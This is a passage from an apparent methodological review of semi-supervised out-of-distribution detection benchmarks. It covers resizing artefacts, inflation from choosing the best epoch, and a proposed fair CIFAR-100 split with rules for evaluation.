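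SCOOD, a 2021 benchmark, removes the resizing artefacts and counts outlier images as in-distribution (ID) if they show a known class. On its CIFAR-10 test, UOOD accepted 73% of outliers, compared with 50% for the energy score, even though UOOD had also trained on unlabelled Tiny ImageNet images. Both methods had all the CIFAR-10 labels.

Larger photographs have a related problem. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged them again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences identified the source dataset 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the photographs themselves. The differences also reflect each photograph's original size and sharpness, so they are not purely a product of resizing. A detector could therefore separate two collections without recognising anything in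 the pictures. Results from the far outlier tests of CLIP-based methods should also be read cautiously, because their outliers come from collections other than ImageNet.

### Choosing the best epoch

Reporting the epoch that scores best on the test data favours unstable methods. The best of ten independent results lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Picking the best of ten epochs would therefore add about 3 points to a method whose accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between epochs, but less than 1 point if the standard deviation is half a point. Neighbouring epochs give similar results, so the real gain is usually smaller, but it could still reverse a ranking decided by one or two points.

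### A fair test

A fair test would keep the images' origin and processing the same and change only their classes. CIFAR-100 suits this because its 100 classes form 20 groups of five related classes. In each group, three classes could be known, one could appear only in the pool and one only in the test. This gives 60 known classes, 20 classes of seen outliers and 20 of unseen ones, with each outlier class related to three known classes.

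The researchers would then follow these rules:

- They repeat the test with, for example, 5, 10 and 25 labels per class.
- They draw a new labelled set for each repeat, because with so few labels the choice of images matters.
- They count every label used for validation or calibration as part of the total.
- They fix the number of epochs and all other settings without looking at test images or known outliers.
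- They set the threshold on held-out labelled images, and report the shares of ID images, seen outliers and unseen outliers that it accepts.

Holding out one image per class would give 60 calibration images, just enough for the 95% guarantee if the threshold is set at their lowest score. With five labels per class, that would leave four per class for training.

Ten or more repeats would be better than the usual three to five. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and patches of Tiny ImageNet in the pool, TSL's FPR95 on the shrunken pictures was 16 points lower than STEP's, but TSL's standard deviation over four runs was 11 points. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 points, so the two methods could be equally good. Zhou and colleagues used five random seeds but do not say whether they also drew new labelled images for each seed.

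Recent studies each meet some of these conditions.

| Study | Labels per class | Near outliers | Outlier classes absent from the pool | Measures actual decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues (2025) | 5, 10 and 25 | Yes | Not in the main comparison | Yes |
| *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) | 20 and 50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) | 1 and 16 | Yes | No pool | No |
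| Tamang and colleagues (2026) | 1 to 32 | Yes | No pool | No |

The last column matters because a detector can reject too many inputs without lowering its AUROC. Kong and colleagues found this problem in OpenMatch using their balanced open-set accuracy. The two studies without a pool, which both adapt CLIP, report AUROC and FPR95, so they do not test whether a user could have set the threshold.

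Kong and colleagues' main comparison puts every unknown CIFAR-100 class in the pool, which leaves none to serve as an unseen outlier. Chen and colleagues' 2026 rerun has the same limitation, although it uses validation data to choose the best epoch, which removes one source of inflated results. *ProSub* divides Tiny ImageNet into known, seen and unseen classes, which shows that such a split is practical.
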